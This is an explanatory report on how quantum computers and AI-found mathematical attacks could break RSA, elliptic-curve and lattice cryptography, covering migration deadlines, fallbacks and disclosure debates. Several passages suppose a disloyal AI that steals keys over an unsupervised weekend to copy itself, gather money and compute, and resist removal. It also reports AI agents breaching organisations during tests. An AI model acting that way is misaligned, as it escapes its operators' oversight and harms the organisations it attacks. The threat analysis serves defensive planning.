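Adding machines speeds up this attack much more than it speeds up an attack on AES. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 prepared machines finish in about 1.4 minutes, 6.5 times as fast as one. The thief would then succeed about 87% of the time. Owners could reduce the risk by sending payments privately to a miner they trust, but protecting every payment would require Bitcoin to adopt post-quantum signatures.

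Even that change would not protect coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, because nobody can move them to a new address. Babbush and colleagues estimate that these dormant, exposed holdings total up to 2.3 million bitcoins. The network could protect them only by changing its rules to stop anyone from spending them with the old signatures.

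## What would happen if the machine arrived early

The damage from a code-breaking machine would depend on how many systems still used RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography when it began operating. By December 2026 most web browsing no longer relied on them for secrecy, but almost all digital signatures were still made with them.

### How far replacement has gone

Cloudflare says 73% of people's browser connections to its network now use post-quantum key agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The share was 52% a year earlier. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates, so most people got the new protection without doing anything.

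That figure covers only connections between visitors and Cloudflare, which passes requests on to a website's own computers, called origin servers. Only 18% of those servers can use post-quantum key agreement. A medical form might travel safely from a phone to Cloudflare, then continue to the origin server under a key that a quantum computer could recover. Both numbers describe Cloudflare's traffic and customers, according to its *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, so they may not hold for the rest of the internet. Tom's Hardware suspects that many industries that don't serve consumers are further behind.

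The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started. In June, Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) listed only the company's own early pilots and forecast no broad support before 2027. Part of the problem is the size of the new signatures. An elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and a browser checks several signatures each time it connects. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping in the new signatures would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

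Merkle tree certificates avoid most of that overhead. A certificate authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top of the tree, which browsers download in advance. A website then proves that its certificate belongs to the tree by sending one hash for each level. For a million certificates, it sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, chose this design in June 2026. Cloudflare plans to issue such certificates from early 2027 and has applied to join four of the lists of trusted authorities that browsers and operating systems use (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*).

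Progress outside the web is uneven. According to Cloudflare's summary of a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, buyers can already get post-quantum versions of most cloud platforms, chat software and disk encryption. They can't yet count on them for routers, firewalls, email, databases or the systems that manage logins. Devices with a key fixed in the hardware are harder still to upgrade, because their owners may have to buy new ones.

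### The deadlines

The US dates for civilian agencies come from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, and *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026), the budget office's instructions from two days later. National security systems follow separate NSA rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the NSA's date for new purchases and Google's target. On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. The UK and EU dates come from plans their governments published in 2025.

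| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's products | 2027 |
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Key agreement on US civilian agencies' priority systems | End of 2030 |
| High-risk uses in the EU | End of 2030 |
| Signatures on US civilian agencies' priority systems | End of 2031 |
| The UK's highest-priority systems | 2031 |
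| Existing US national security systems | Between 2030 and 2033 |
| Most remaining systems in the US government, the UK and the EU | 2035 |

A superintelligent system that started today with a well-funded laboratory might finish the machine in one and a half to five years, between mid-2028 and late 2031. If the machine arrived in mid-2028, only Cloudflare would have finished replacing its vulnerable cryptography. If it arrived in late 2031, the US government would have replaced key agreement on its most important systems and be about to finish replacing their signatures, but its ordinary systems could need four more years.

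Priority systems include those whose failure could cause deaths. OMB also told agencies to include login systems that use vulnerable algorithms and anything holding data that will still be sensitive in 2030. MeriTalk reports that agencies had 120 days to submit their plans, so the plans were due in late October. The order sets no deadline for private owners of power grids, banks and hospitals, and only directs some agencies to help them. Contractors may face more pressure, because the order calls for rules that would make them comply by the end of 2030.

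An agency could also meet its deadline and remain vulnerable. Cloudflare points out that the order never defines "transition", so a system might support the new methods while still accepting the old ones. Something similar happened with SSL 3.0, an obsolete way of securing web connections that many servers still accepted so that old browsers could connect. Researchers showed how to attack it in 2014, and it took years for everyone to turn it off.

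### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of expert forecasts, devised a simple test of whether a migration will finish soon enough. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the migration takes and *z* the years until the machine exists. Data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects the machine in 10 years. The last record it sends under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15. An eavesdropper who stored the records can read them from year 10 onward, so the exposure lasts 5 years. If AI brings the machine forward to year 4, the exposure lasts 11 years, from year 4 to year 15.

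With the earlier date, the hospital would still be using the old encryption when the machine arrived, so for a year an attacker could read new records soon after the hospital sent them. Records sent up to six years before today would also still be sensitive in year 4, and the hospital can't protect copies that somebody has already made. Even if it migrated overnight, 6 of the 11 years of records would remain exposed. "Exposed" here means that an attacker could read any given record, but a machine that breaks 29,000 keys a year would get to only some of them.

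An early machine would worsen the hospital's encryption problem and also create a signature problem that it would not otherwise have. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old key, so *x* drops out of the condition, leaving *y* > *z*. If migration takes 5 years and the machine arrives in year 10, the hospital has 5 years to spare. If the machine arrives in year 4, an attacker has a year in which to log in as an administrator or sign malicious software.

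In the April post announcing its former 2029 target, Cloudflare (2026) warns that if the machine is close, "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic." Google has prioritized securing signatures over protecting traffic that could be recorded now and decrypted later. Cloudflare takes this to mean Google worries the machine could arrive as early as 2030.

Cloudflare expects the move to quantum-safe signatures to take years, because browsers, servers, certificate authorities and public logs all have to change together. Once an organisation has switched off the old methods, it also has to replace every password and access token that those methods protected.

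For a device whose key is fixed in hardware, *y* is the time until the last such device leaves service. If a factory buys a controller today and runs it for 15 years, and the machine arrives in year 4, the controller will accept forged firmware for the remaining 11 years.

### What would fail, and what could replace it

Nobody has seen how a power company or a bank copes with a quantum attacker, but past break-ins give some idea, because hackers have often gained similar access by stealing passwords and keys.

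Ordinary card payments would hold up fairly well. A chip card and the bank that issued it share a symmetric key, which the bank uses to check each purchase over the network. RSA matters mainly when a shop's terminal approves a card offline, and banks could stop allowing that. Online banking and transfers between banks depend much more on public keys. For these, banks could fall back on slower checks such as spending limits, delays, phone calls and reversing payments. In 2016 thieves used stolen credentials to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, but they got away with about $81 million because other banks stopped most of the payments.

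A bank can change its website's key within hours, but this helps only if customers' browsers accept a post-quantum certificate and refuse the old kind. The bank keeps its most important keys in tamper-resistant modules, which CISA lists among the products still moving to post-quantum cryptography, so replacing the modules in an emergency could take months.

A software maker that learned its signing key was broken could shut down its update servers at once. It could then publish the hash of each genuine update by another route, such as a newspaper or a phone line. Customers could check the file against the hash by hand, because SHA-256 would still be safe. This would work for a company with an IT department, but it wouldn't be practical for a hundred million phones. Pausing updates would also leave known security flaws unfixed.

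The maker can replace the key with one last update, but so can the attacker, and whoever updates a device first controls which key it trusts. Makers therefore need to add a post-quantum key before the machine exists. For connected phones and laptops, that takes weeks once the software is ready.

Many industrial controllers obey any command that reaches them without checking for a signature, and power companies protect them by keeping outsiders off the network. An attacker with a quantum computer would target the keys that control access to that network, such as those for remote logins. Power companies could respond by cutting remote access and operating equipment by hand. After hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by going to substations and closing the breakers manually.

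That would be harder to sustain across a whole country for weeks, and companies that have automated heavily may no longer have enough staff who know how to do it. Permanent replacement is slow because industrial equipment often runs for decades. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports that the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed immediately. The advice covers national security systems, but it would also suit a power station.

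Some private messages already have protection. Signal added post-quantum key agreement in 2023 and Apple's iMessage followed in 2024. The maker of a messaging app can also update most of its users within days. Mobile networks identify each phone by a symmetric key on the SIM card, so calls would probably keep working. Email and the private networks that link company offices are further behind. Cloudflare says that suppliers of IPsec, a common way to build such networks, had no shared standard and shipped incompatible post-quantum designs, which delayed adoption by years.

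Cryptocurrencies have the weakest fallback, because no bank can reverse a theft. Even after Bitcoin's users agreed on post-quantum signatures, each owner would have to move their coins. Bitcoin handles roughly half a million payments a day, so if 50 million wallets each needed one payment, the move would take at least 100 days, even if the network processed no ordinary payments. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which would slow the move further.

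A cryptocurrency's price could collapse long before that. Babbush and Neven (2026) note in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a cryptocurrency's value rests partly on public confidence, so even a false claim about a quantum attack can do damage. Babbush and colleagues also discuss "digital salvage" laws, which would regulate who may recover or destroy coins whose owners are dead or absent, much as salvage law deals with shipwrecks. Such a law would give honest finders a legal way to recover coins, but it wouldn't stop a thief beyond the reach of the courts.

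### Who holds the machine

A state that built the machine in secret would have good reason to hide its use too. Reading recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's network, while investigators can discover a forged certificate. Cloudflare therefore expects the owner of a fast machine to concentrate on recordings. Sophie Schmieg of Google compares the situation to the Second World War, when the Allies read Germany's Enigma messages and took care not to reveal it. Nobody would notice the loss of secrets, perhaps for years, and everyone outside that state would keep planning around a wrong value of *z*.

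If the state's machine took nine months to break each key, the state would gain far more from breaking a long-lived signing or login key than from decrypting one recorded conversation. It would therefore be more tempted to forge signatures or logins, which would make it more likely to get caught.

Of the three holders, a company that built the machine in public would be the least risky, because the world would get some warning. The company would probably show smaller machines first, since customers and investors would want to see results. Browser makers could then set a date for rejecting old certificates, and governments could demand control over who used the machine and for what. The company would still face spies, dishonest employees and pressure from its own government. The warning also wouldn't protect messages that somebody had already recorded.

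An AI system acting against its operators would have more use for keys to data centres, cloud accounts and software updates than for old diplomatic cables. Those keys would let it copy itself, get money and computing power, and make itself hard to remove. With a fast machine that takes 18 minutes per key, an AI left unsupervised for one weekend could recover about 160 keys. Switching the machine off on Monday wouldn't help, because the AI would no longer need it. Somebody would have to work out which keys it had taken and replace each one.

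Unlike a state, a disloyal AI would be using hardware that its operators control, and they would probably notice a computation that occupied a slow machine for months. The danger from such an AI therefore depends heavily on whether the first code-breaking machine is fast.

### From access to lasting catastrophe

Westerbaan told Ostrovsky that a machine arriving before the migration finished could lead to data leaks, extortion and businesses knocked offline. Those are serious harms, but businesses regularly recover from them. To cause lasting damage, an attacker who had broken the keys would also have to use that access to destroy systems or data, do it in many places before defenders reacted, and leave the victims unable to rebuild.

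A 2017 attack shows how much damage the first two steps can do. Hackers hid destructive software, later named NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computers and rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. It was lucky that a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline before the attack, because that office held the only surviving copy of the system that controlled its users' logins.

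A quantum attacker could do the same through many software makers at once. Recovery would also be harder than it was for Maersk, because the usual repair tools, such as remote logins and signed updates, couldn't be trusted, and technicians and spare computers elsewhere wouldn't be free to help. Some losses would be permanent, such as the theft of bitcoins, the murder of an informant or the death of a patient while a hospital's systems are down. If the attackers used their access to wreck large power transformers, replacing them could take more than a year.

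Even so, there is a strong case that recovery would be possible. Engineers don't need public-key cryptography to rebuild trust. They can carry a new post-quantum key to a site on a memory stick, reinstall software from a disk stored offline, and check its hash against a printed list. Symmetric encryption would still work, so an organisation could hand out secret keys in person. This would be slow and expensive, but it requires no new technology, and the most important sites would come first. MeriTalk quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who says that once an attacker gets in, segmentation determines "whether that's an incident or a catastrophe." Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in at one point doesn't open everything else.

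An early machine in hostile hands could plausibly cause the most expensive cyberattack in history, with some deaths. Broken keys alone seem unlikely to cause a collapse that societies couldn't reverse. Such a collapse becomes more plausible if the attacker keeps disrupting repairs, as a superintelligent system might, by breaking new keys as fast as people install them. But this works only if the new keys are still vulnerable to quantum computers. If defenders install post-quantum keys, the quantum computer gives the attacker no further advantage, and the outcome depends on what else the AI can do.

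### Whether to publish attack designs

Researchers who find a quantum attack that needs fewer computing resources have to decide how much to reveal. People who find ordinary software flaws have mostly settled on telling the maker privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. Babbush and Neven say that cryptocurrencies complicate this compromise, because an unsupported claim about an attack can itself shake public confidence in a coin.

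Google therefore published only its zero-knowledge proof, a type of cryptographic proof, and the size of its elliptic-curve circuits. It also discussed the work with the US government. Babbush and Neven urge other teams to do the same.

The announcement helped defenders. Within about a week, Cloudflare set its 2029 target, citing both Google's result and Oratomic's. Withholding the circuits probably helped much less, because an independent group published a design of similar size in June, two to three months later, and no machine existed in the meantime that could run them. Withholding circuits would help more if a suitable machine were nearly finished.

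Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to threaten mathematics close to that used in the post-quantum standards. Cloudflare recounts that experts found a fundamental error in it after ten days. They could do this because they had the whole paper. A zero-knowledge proof covers only the claims its makers chose to test, and the first version of Google's proof had a flaw.

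Scott Aaronson warned at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what an attack requires, and Cloudflare believes that this has now happened. If so, the public numbers are only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, which is a problem for anyone using Mosca's inequality, because *z* depends on those numbers. Google's approach of publishing the number of qubits and gates but withholding the circuit is a reasonable response. Those numbers are what defenders need to know, and they lose little by not seeing the circuit, provided someone independent has checked it.

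### How AI could speed up the migration

The same AI abilities that might bring the machine forward could also shorten the migration. MeriTalk reports that changing cryptography takes so long partly because many applications and devices come with their own copy of it, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Much of this is repetitive programming. Today's AI agents can already search millions of lines of code for RSA and elliptic curves, write the replacement, and test that the new version still works with everything around it.

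They could also help decide what to fix first. Cloudflare advises organisations not to wait for a complete inventory of every algorithm they use, because it is slow to produce and soon goes out of date. Cloudflare suggests asking what would happen if each system were broken, how likely that is and what could be done about it. An AI could draft those answers from network records and documentation, though people who know the business would have to correct them.

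Other parts of the work would go no faster. Suppliers have to agree on standards, government laboratories have to certify cryptographic software before US agencies can rely on it, and technicians have to replace controllers at pumping stations. The formula for speeding up a quantum project applies here too. If 40% of the hospital's 5-year migration is software work and AI makes that part ten times faster, the migration takes 3.2 years. With a machine in year 4, the hospital would replace its signatures about 10 months early instead of a year late. Its records would still be exposed for 9.2 years.

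Rushing out new cryptographic code is also risky, because a mistake in it can open a hole that an ordinary hacker can use. Installing a faulty login system in 2027 would be a bad way to defend against a machine that might not arrive until 2033. This may be why Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Otto's readers that most users should take "a measured approach" while organisations with sensitive data or critical systems speed up.

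For long-lived equipment, buying decisions matter more than programming. If a water company orders a controller in 2027 with an elliptic-curve key fixed in its hardware, no AI can change that key later, and the company may have to keep using the controller into the 2040s.

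## Whether an AI would need a quantum computer to defeat encryption

An AI might be able to defeat encryption without a quantum computer. It could find a mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers, or it could leave the encryption intact and take messages or keys from the computers and people that hold them. AI systems made progress on both approaches in 2026.

### Why the mathematics might give way

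Nobody has proved that factoring, elliptic-curve logarithms or lattice problems are hard. A proof would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. It would also show that P and NP are different, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 1970s. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class whose answers a computer can check that quickly. Factoring is in NP because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, so a proof that it has no fast algorithm would show that the two classes differ.

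Discovering that P equals NP wouldn't necessarily be a disaster for cryptography. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect would depend on how efficiently someone could solve the underlying problems.

Without a proof, cryptographers set key sizes according to the best attack they know. For discrete logarithms, a simple trick is faster than trying every answer. In the earlier example, an eavesdropper wants the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 15 after division by 17. She lists the remainders for the powers 0 to 3, which are 1, 3, 9 and 10. She then divides 15 by 3⁴, which modulo 17 means multiplying by 4, and gets 9. On her list, 9 is the remainder for 3², so the secret power is 4 + 2 = 6.

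With N possible powers, this takes about √N steps. For a 256-bit curve, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than all the world's computers could perform. As with quantum attacks, a much faster method would have to exploit a special feature of the curve.

Factoring has better shortcuts, which is why RSA keys are so much longer. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September. Claude coordinated computing capacity but did not find a new algorithm. Factoring a 617-digit RSA number would take roughly 30 billion times as much computing, by the usual formula for the best factoring method, so only new mathematics would threaten it.

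Lattice cryptography is based on the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. Without the errors, school algebra is enough. Suppose a secret consists of the numbers 2 and 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. An attacker knows that 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second gives 9, and that 5 times the first plus 2 times the second gives 3. Solving the two equations reveals the secret. But if a random error changes the 9 to a 10, the same method gives 14 and 9 instead of 2 and 5.

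ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for key agreement, uses equations with hundreds of unknowns and takes remainders after division by 3,329, as Patton and Schwabe (2025) explain in *Prepping for post-quantum*. Its designers gave the equations a pattern to make the keys smaller and the arithmetic faster. Within each block, every row of multipliers is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns "structured." The pattern might also help an attacker.

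### HAWK and shortened AES

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had found weaknesses in two cryptographic designs. The more consequential weakness was in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme based on structured lattices. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the result as a new way to recover HAWK's private keys.

The attack roughly halves the size of the blocks an attacker's program must process, and the number of steps needed to process a block grows exponentially with its size. Halving the size therefore reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For example, an attack that should have taken 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴.

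HAWK had passed two rounds of NIST review and was in the third, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on fast-feed. Its developer withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. This is good evidence that AI can help find design flaws that specialists have missed, although no one had yet adopted HAWK as a standard.

The other result concerned AES, which scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 for AES-128 and 14 for AES-256. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's models found weaknesses in these shortened versions, and the findings compromised no production system, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). In the 25 years since AES became a standard, no attack on a shortened version has led to a practical attack on the full cipher.

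### The lattice papers of November

On 16 November, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of lattice results that unreleased Claude models had found. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers, and the reviewers, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published their verdict in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the signature standard. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the number of entries in one row of a shifting block. It grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

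Such an algorithm can be much slower in practice even if it is much faster in theory. Suppose, for example, that an old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one takes *n*^(20 log *n*), with logarithms to base 2.

| *n* | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack starts to outperform the older one at an *n* somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, where no computer could run either attack. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use an *n* of 256. For the new attack to outperform the older one at that size, someone would have to reduce the 20 in its formula to less than 2.

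The real attack has the same weakness. CIRG used AI models to optimise it and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. It found that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be under 10¹⁰⁷.

Some reports printed the exponent as ordinary digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as "21000" and applies it to qubits instead of operations. That makes the attack look almost feasible, because 21,000 qubits is about the size of the smallest machines researchers have proposed for breaking RSA.

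Stronger versions of the ML-KEM standard also don't favour the attack, because they add blocks but keep *n* at 256, and the attack gains its advantage as *n* grows. The number of blocks appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, so adding blocks makes the attack much slower.

The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, so an AI would still have to build one to use it. It targets the replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, so if someone made it practical, a quantum computer could threaten organisations that had already switched to those replacements. Anthropic told the reviewers that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

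CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time. The attacks are "slightly subexponential", so their running time still grows almost as fast as an exponential. CIRG reports no practical consequences, but the refutation of a conjecture that many researchers relied on is a reason to be less confident in other conjectures.

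Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the blog thezvi that the main result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, and said it had tried and failed to turn the attack into a practical threat. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the shifting pattern.

CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but still recommends continuing the migration, because delay would leave people relying on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

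In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) is more pessimistic. Assuming the result is correct, he no longer considers these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and he expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. He adds that researchers very often improve an algorithm's constants. By contrast, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a mistake that does more harm than the attack.

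Closing this gap would take another new idea rather than ordinary tuning, and a superintelligent system might have one. The number of qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 has fallen twentyfold since 2019, a factor of about 2⁴, while this attack would have to improve by a factor of more than 2⁸⁰⁰ to match the older attacks. But claims about lattices also take time to check. In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft claiming an even faster quantum algorithm for a related problem. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, links to a machine-checked refutation of that claim.

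### The warnings of December

Before the papers appeared, rumours spread that an AI company could break RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces them to a comment by Aaronson, who said he was "virtually certain" that AI labs were holding back important results, and to social media posts that Elon Musk amplified. The lattice papers had nothing to do with RSA, and for two days the alarm seemed to be a misunderstanding.

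On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ...". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal offices also said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers.

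That evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement contains no technical information. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, added that his company had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal", as Robinson reports in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*.

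According to CNA, the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries. The newspaper also reported that RSA was unaffected, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). The RSA claim is hard to reconcile with Prince's reply in techAU's *Current cryptography has a flaw*. Asked which systems were affected, he told people to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. He may have been giving general advice, since a quantum computer would break both.

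On 3 December Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on the P-256 curve from 15 March 2027. Visitors to an affected website will see a full-page warning. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it was also moving away from certificates that use P-256, but gave no date.

The change affects a large part of the web. Authorities with P-256 keys signed 173.2 million of the new certificates counted in November, or 27.5%, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, expects little disruption because nearly all these certificates will expire before the deadline and most sites will get a suitable replacement at renewal. He also notes that Chrome won't reject a certificate merely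 because the website's own key uses P-256. Prioritizing authorities' keys would make sense if breaking even one key took a lot of resources, since an authority's key lets an attacker impersonate almost any site.

### What cryptographers infer about P-256

By 4 December nobody had publicly named the weakened algorithm, described the attack or said how much computation it requires. The official statements confirm only that the discoveries exist and affect some cryptography in use.

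Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasons that a better quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without progress on quantum hardware, and the agencies didn't mention any such progress. The NSA told operators to look for several cryptographic methods in their systems, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. RSA wasn't on the list, and the NSA accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as temporary substitutes.

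The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA didn't describe any of the methods as broken, and that none had approval for national security systems. P-256 would probably have appeared on any such list, because the agency dropped it from its recommendations in 2015.

Google's decision is better evidence, because Google acted against P-256 while continuing to accept RSA and P-384. This would do little to protect against a quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm needs only about 3.4 times as many gates for a 384-bit curve as for a 256-bit one. A machine that broke P-256 in 20 minutes would break P-384 in just over an hour.

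The longer key could help enormously against an attack run on ordinary computers. If someone had found a method that takes the fourth root of N steps instead of the square root, breaking P-256 would take 2⁶⁴ steps and breaking P-384 would take 2⁹⁶. An attacker who could break P-256 in a day would need about 12 million years for P-384. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved knows whether the real attack scales this way, but if it does, Google's choice makes sense.

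Other experts are divided or lack first-hand knowledge. Alfred Menezes, an elliptic-curve specialist, also pointed to P-256, CNA reports, while the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said nothing in the browser makers' response suggests they believe a practical break exists today. According to Infobae, Mozilla understands that there has been a substantial advance using ordinary computers, but nobody shared the findings with it. According to UA.News' *Chrome припинить довіру до частини HTTPS-сертифікатів 15 березня*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 may be broken, though the nature and scale of the risk remain unclear.

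Wang goes further and suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness since 2015. He argues that the agency's rules from that year were stricter for elliptic curves than for RSA, and that it later opposed combining elliptic curves with post-quantum methods. But the NSA now permits one such combination because it is widely available, and Valsorda sees this as a sign that the agency had opposed them only to keep systems simple. Wang's theory fits some of the facts, but he has no direct evidence for it.

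If ordinary computers could exploit a weakness in 256-bit curves, an AI would not need a quantum computer to break keys that use them, though the attack might still take too much computing power to use widely. The public evidence makes such a weakness likely enough to justify replacing the curves quickly, but gives no comparable reason to think that RSA is broken.

### Going around the cryptography

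Encryption protects a message in transit and in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the message before anyone can read it. An attacker who controls that computer can read it too, however strong the cipher is. AI systems can already look for ways to break into computers.

Some of these are flaws in the software that performs the encryption. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two libraries that many programs rely on for cryptography. The vulnerabilities came from programmers' mistakes in the code, not from the mathematics. More often the flaw is elsewhere, in a web server or an office program, and lets an attacker run their own software on the machine. Valsorda, who wants the post-quantum migration to come before all other cryptographic work, acknowledges that such flaws might still matter more than cryptography.

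AI agents have also broken into real organisations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The public accounts of these intrusions do not describe any broken ciphers, and the agents were well short of superintelligence.

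An intruder can then steal keys, or passwords and access tokens that let them log in as someone else. A signing key copied from a developer's computer makes malicious software look genuine, just as a key recovered with Shor's algorithm would. An attacker may not need a software flaw if an employee will approve a login or reset a password for someone who sounds like a colleague. An AI that can send convincing messages to thousands of employees at once needs only one of them to make a mistake.

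An intruder using these methods has to find a way into each target, and defenders can spot the intrusion, repair the flaw and replace the keys. The most valuable keys are also the hardest to steal. Certificate authorities keep their root keys in tamper-resistant modules, often disconnected from any network and locked in guarded rooms, so an AI would need a person to go there and help it.

### What a quantum computer would still add

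A quantum computer needs only the public key, so it would work even where an attacker can't break into a system or deceive anyone. This matters most for decrypting recorded traffic and forging signatures. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) reports that Google gives these two risks as reasons for its own transition.

Breaking into a computer often won't help an attacker read encrypted traffic recorded earlier. In modern web connections, the two computers delete each session's key afterwards, so an attacker who takes over both of them later won't find it. If the users have also deleted the messages, the recording is the only copy left, and a quantum computer could still decrypt it. That ability would matter most to spies with large archives of recordings. It would matter less for ordinary email, which usually stays on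 a server that someone could break into.

A quantum computer would give an attacker a greater advantage in forgery. The attacker could compute a root key without going near the guarded room that holds it, so the owner would have no intrusion to discover. The owner might learn of the attack only after the attacker had used the key to sign a forged certificate or a malicious update. With the machine, the attacker could also take dormant bitcoins, which have no active owner to hack or deceive.

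For an AI that wanted money, computing power or copies of itself on other machines, these advantages would rarely justify the wait. It could start breaking into systems at once, while building the quantum computer would probably take one and a half to five years and require a well-funded laboratory. A quantum computer would become more valuable if software became much more secure, which could happen because defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws. But the years needed to secure that much software would also give people time to replace RSA and elliptic curves.

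A new mathematical attack that ran fast on ordinary computers would be more useful to a superintelligent AI than a quantum computer. It would decrypt old recorded messages and forge signatures just as a quantum computer would, but the AI would not have to build or hide a laboratory. The attack would also be much easier to spread, because anyone could copy the algorithm as a file. CBS News notes that AI companies have proved hackable, so thieves could steal any code-breaking method their models discover. If such an attack works on 256-bit elliptic curves, a quantum computer would mainly add the ability to break RSA and the longer curves.
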